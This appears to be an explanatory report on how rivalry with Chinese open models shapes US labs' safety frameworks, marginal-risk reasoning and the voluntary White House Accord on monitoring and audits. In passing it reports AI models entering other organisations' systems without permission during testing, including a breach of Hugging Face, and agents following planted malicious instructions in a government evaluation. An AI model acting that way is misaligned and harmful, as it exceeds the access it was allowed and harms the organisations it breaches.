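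Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, although other news could explain a one-day move. The company had also just raised $81 billion, so its delay does not show what a lab short of money would do.

### How much safety a lead can buy

When a lab decides alone, its lead over its closest rival limits how long it can pause for safety work without falling behind. Suppose a lab is 30 days ahead of a US rival and 93 days ahead of Moonshot. A pause that set it back 42 days would put it 12 days behind the US rival but leave it 51 days ahead of Moonshot.

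A rule that slowed every US lab equally would remove that limit, and the distance between US and Chinese labs would then matter most. That distance is disputed. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on public tests in early December, while Amodei says the US lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the automation of most office work by about 105 to 150 days, which is longer than a 93-day lead but shorter than a six-month one.

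This comparison probably makes a US slowdown look more dangerous than it would be. Public tests cover only models that labs have released. Chinese labs have fewer chips, so they would take longer to automate their own research. Lambert also thinks that catching up costs less than inventing new methods. If the leaders slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too.

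Lifland and the AI Futures Project think making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible lead, so the US needs an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the US was serious, then try to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, they would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei says much less about international agreements and seems to expect that slowing US labs would be enough.

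Open models lag behind closed ones, which also gives everyone else time to prepare. Lambert calls this lag a "natural buffer" because software companies, for example, can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally capable one. He estimated that K3 had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. He thinks even nine months would be very short.

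### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Each of the three main frontier labs has a voluntary framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. All three have tied some of those safeguards to other developers' behaviour.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause on rivals' releases to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

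OpenAI does not appear to have used this clause, which requires a public acknowledgement that OpenAI seems not to have made. When OpenAI applied the framework to its Astra model, it tightened its safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That made Astra the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger protection.

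OpenAI may change or drop the clause. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, citing Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since the policy's first version in 2023, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

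Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

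Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer protect models that could help design new biological weapons so well that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse them. But for its own models of this kind, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of request. It expects to be able to do that much whatever its rivals do.

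Anthropic has also promised to follow the stricter recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, so a rival's conduct can raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them.

Anthropic loosened its pledge in anticipation of a situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections. It writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It named no particular rival, and in February its closest competitors were American. The old pledge was also less firm than it looked, because earlier versions allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

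Nine months after the weaker pledge, Anthropic still chose to delay its next model. But because the delay was voluntary, the company could speed up again if a rival got closer.

Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some protections would benefit society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. Google does not appear to have announced relaxing any safeguard for this reason.

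### The marginal-risk argument

These clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a closed model without safeguards would help ten attackers succeed, and its safeguards stop nine of them. If no other model could help those nine, the safeguards prevent nine attacks.

If anyone can download an equally capable open model, and eight of the nine blocked attackers switch to it and succeed, the safeguards prevent only one attack. If the open model is weaker and only four succeed, the safeguards prevent five.

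The argument is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because the open model has to match the closed one in the particular ability that makes it dangerous. General test scores are a poor guide to that, since open models lag further behind in hacking than they do overall. And because closed models keep improving, a downloadable model may undercut the safeguards on an older closed model while those on the newest one still matter.

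Marginal risk also covers only misuse by outsiders. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI itself was testing. Safeguards against that kind of failure are no less valuable when Moonshot publishes a model.

The least careful developer can also end up setting the standard. Suppose two labs' safeguards score 80 and 70 on some scale, and an open model's score 20. If both labs promised only to stay more protective than the open model, they could drop to 21. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

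Experts also disagree about how much danger publishing model weights adds. Lambert thinks that publishing the weights of Claude Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had restricted, would have done relatively little harm in July 2026. He expects the risk to grow as models improve, so he wants the strongest ones to stay closed for several months before open models match them.

### Tests of Chinese models' safeguards

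The clauses apply only if the rival's model has weaker safeguards. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. AI agents running on it were also 12 times more likely than those running on US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

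That evaluation is more than a year old and covers one company, so it is a poor guide to K3 or K3.1 Pro. It also came from an agency of a government that wants US models to win customers, but the gap is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

Refusal tests matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The tests still help a company that runs the model as published and wants to know whether a customer could trick it. The risk from a determined attacker depends on what the model can do once its refusals are gone.

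Developers can try to limit this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot says it excluded hacking material when training K3.1 Pro, yet the model still did much better than K3 on a test of exploiting software flaws. That makes it the strongest known candidate for triggering OpenAI's clause. But the test was Moonshot's own, and the score does not establish that K3.1 Pro is as dangerous as the models OpenAI restricts.

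In the summer of 2026, UK and US government testers found K3 well behind the leading models at hacking. These results would have contradicted any US lab that cited K3 at the time to justify weakening its cybersecurity safeguards.

### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the autumn's safety worries was a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with executives from Nvidia, Meta, xAI and the three main frontier labs (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

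The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
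- an independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal requirement, but it acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding".

It followed a run of incidents at US labs. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The four layers address failures like these and would be useful whether or not a Chinese lab was close behind.

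The Accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan argues that it will not slow the race. Audits may lead labs to work harder on safety, but each lab still gains as much as before from reaching the next milestone first. Amodei signed the Accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". Two months later he asked Congress for a law that would bind every US lab to mandatory testing and a limit on development speed.

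No Chinese developer signed the Accord, so Moonshot and DeepSeek bear none of its costs, and a company that downloads their models has to arrange its own checks. The costs to US labs are probably modest so far, because the Accord lets each company decide how much monitoring is enough.

Anthropic will follow the stricter recommendations in its own policy when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. The Accord could help with this among US labs, since outside auditors could give Anthropic some of that confidence about OpenAI and Google, but they will not inspect Moonshot.
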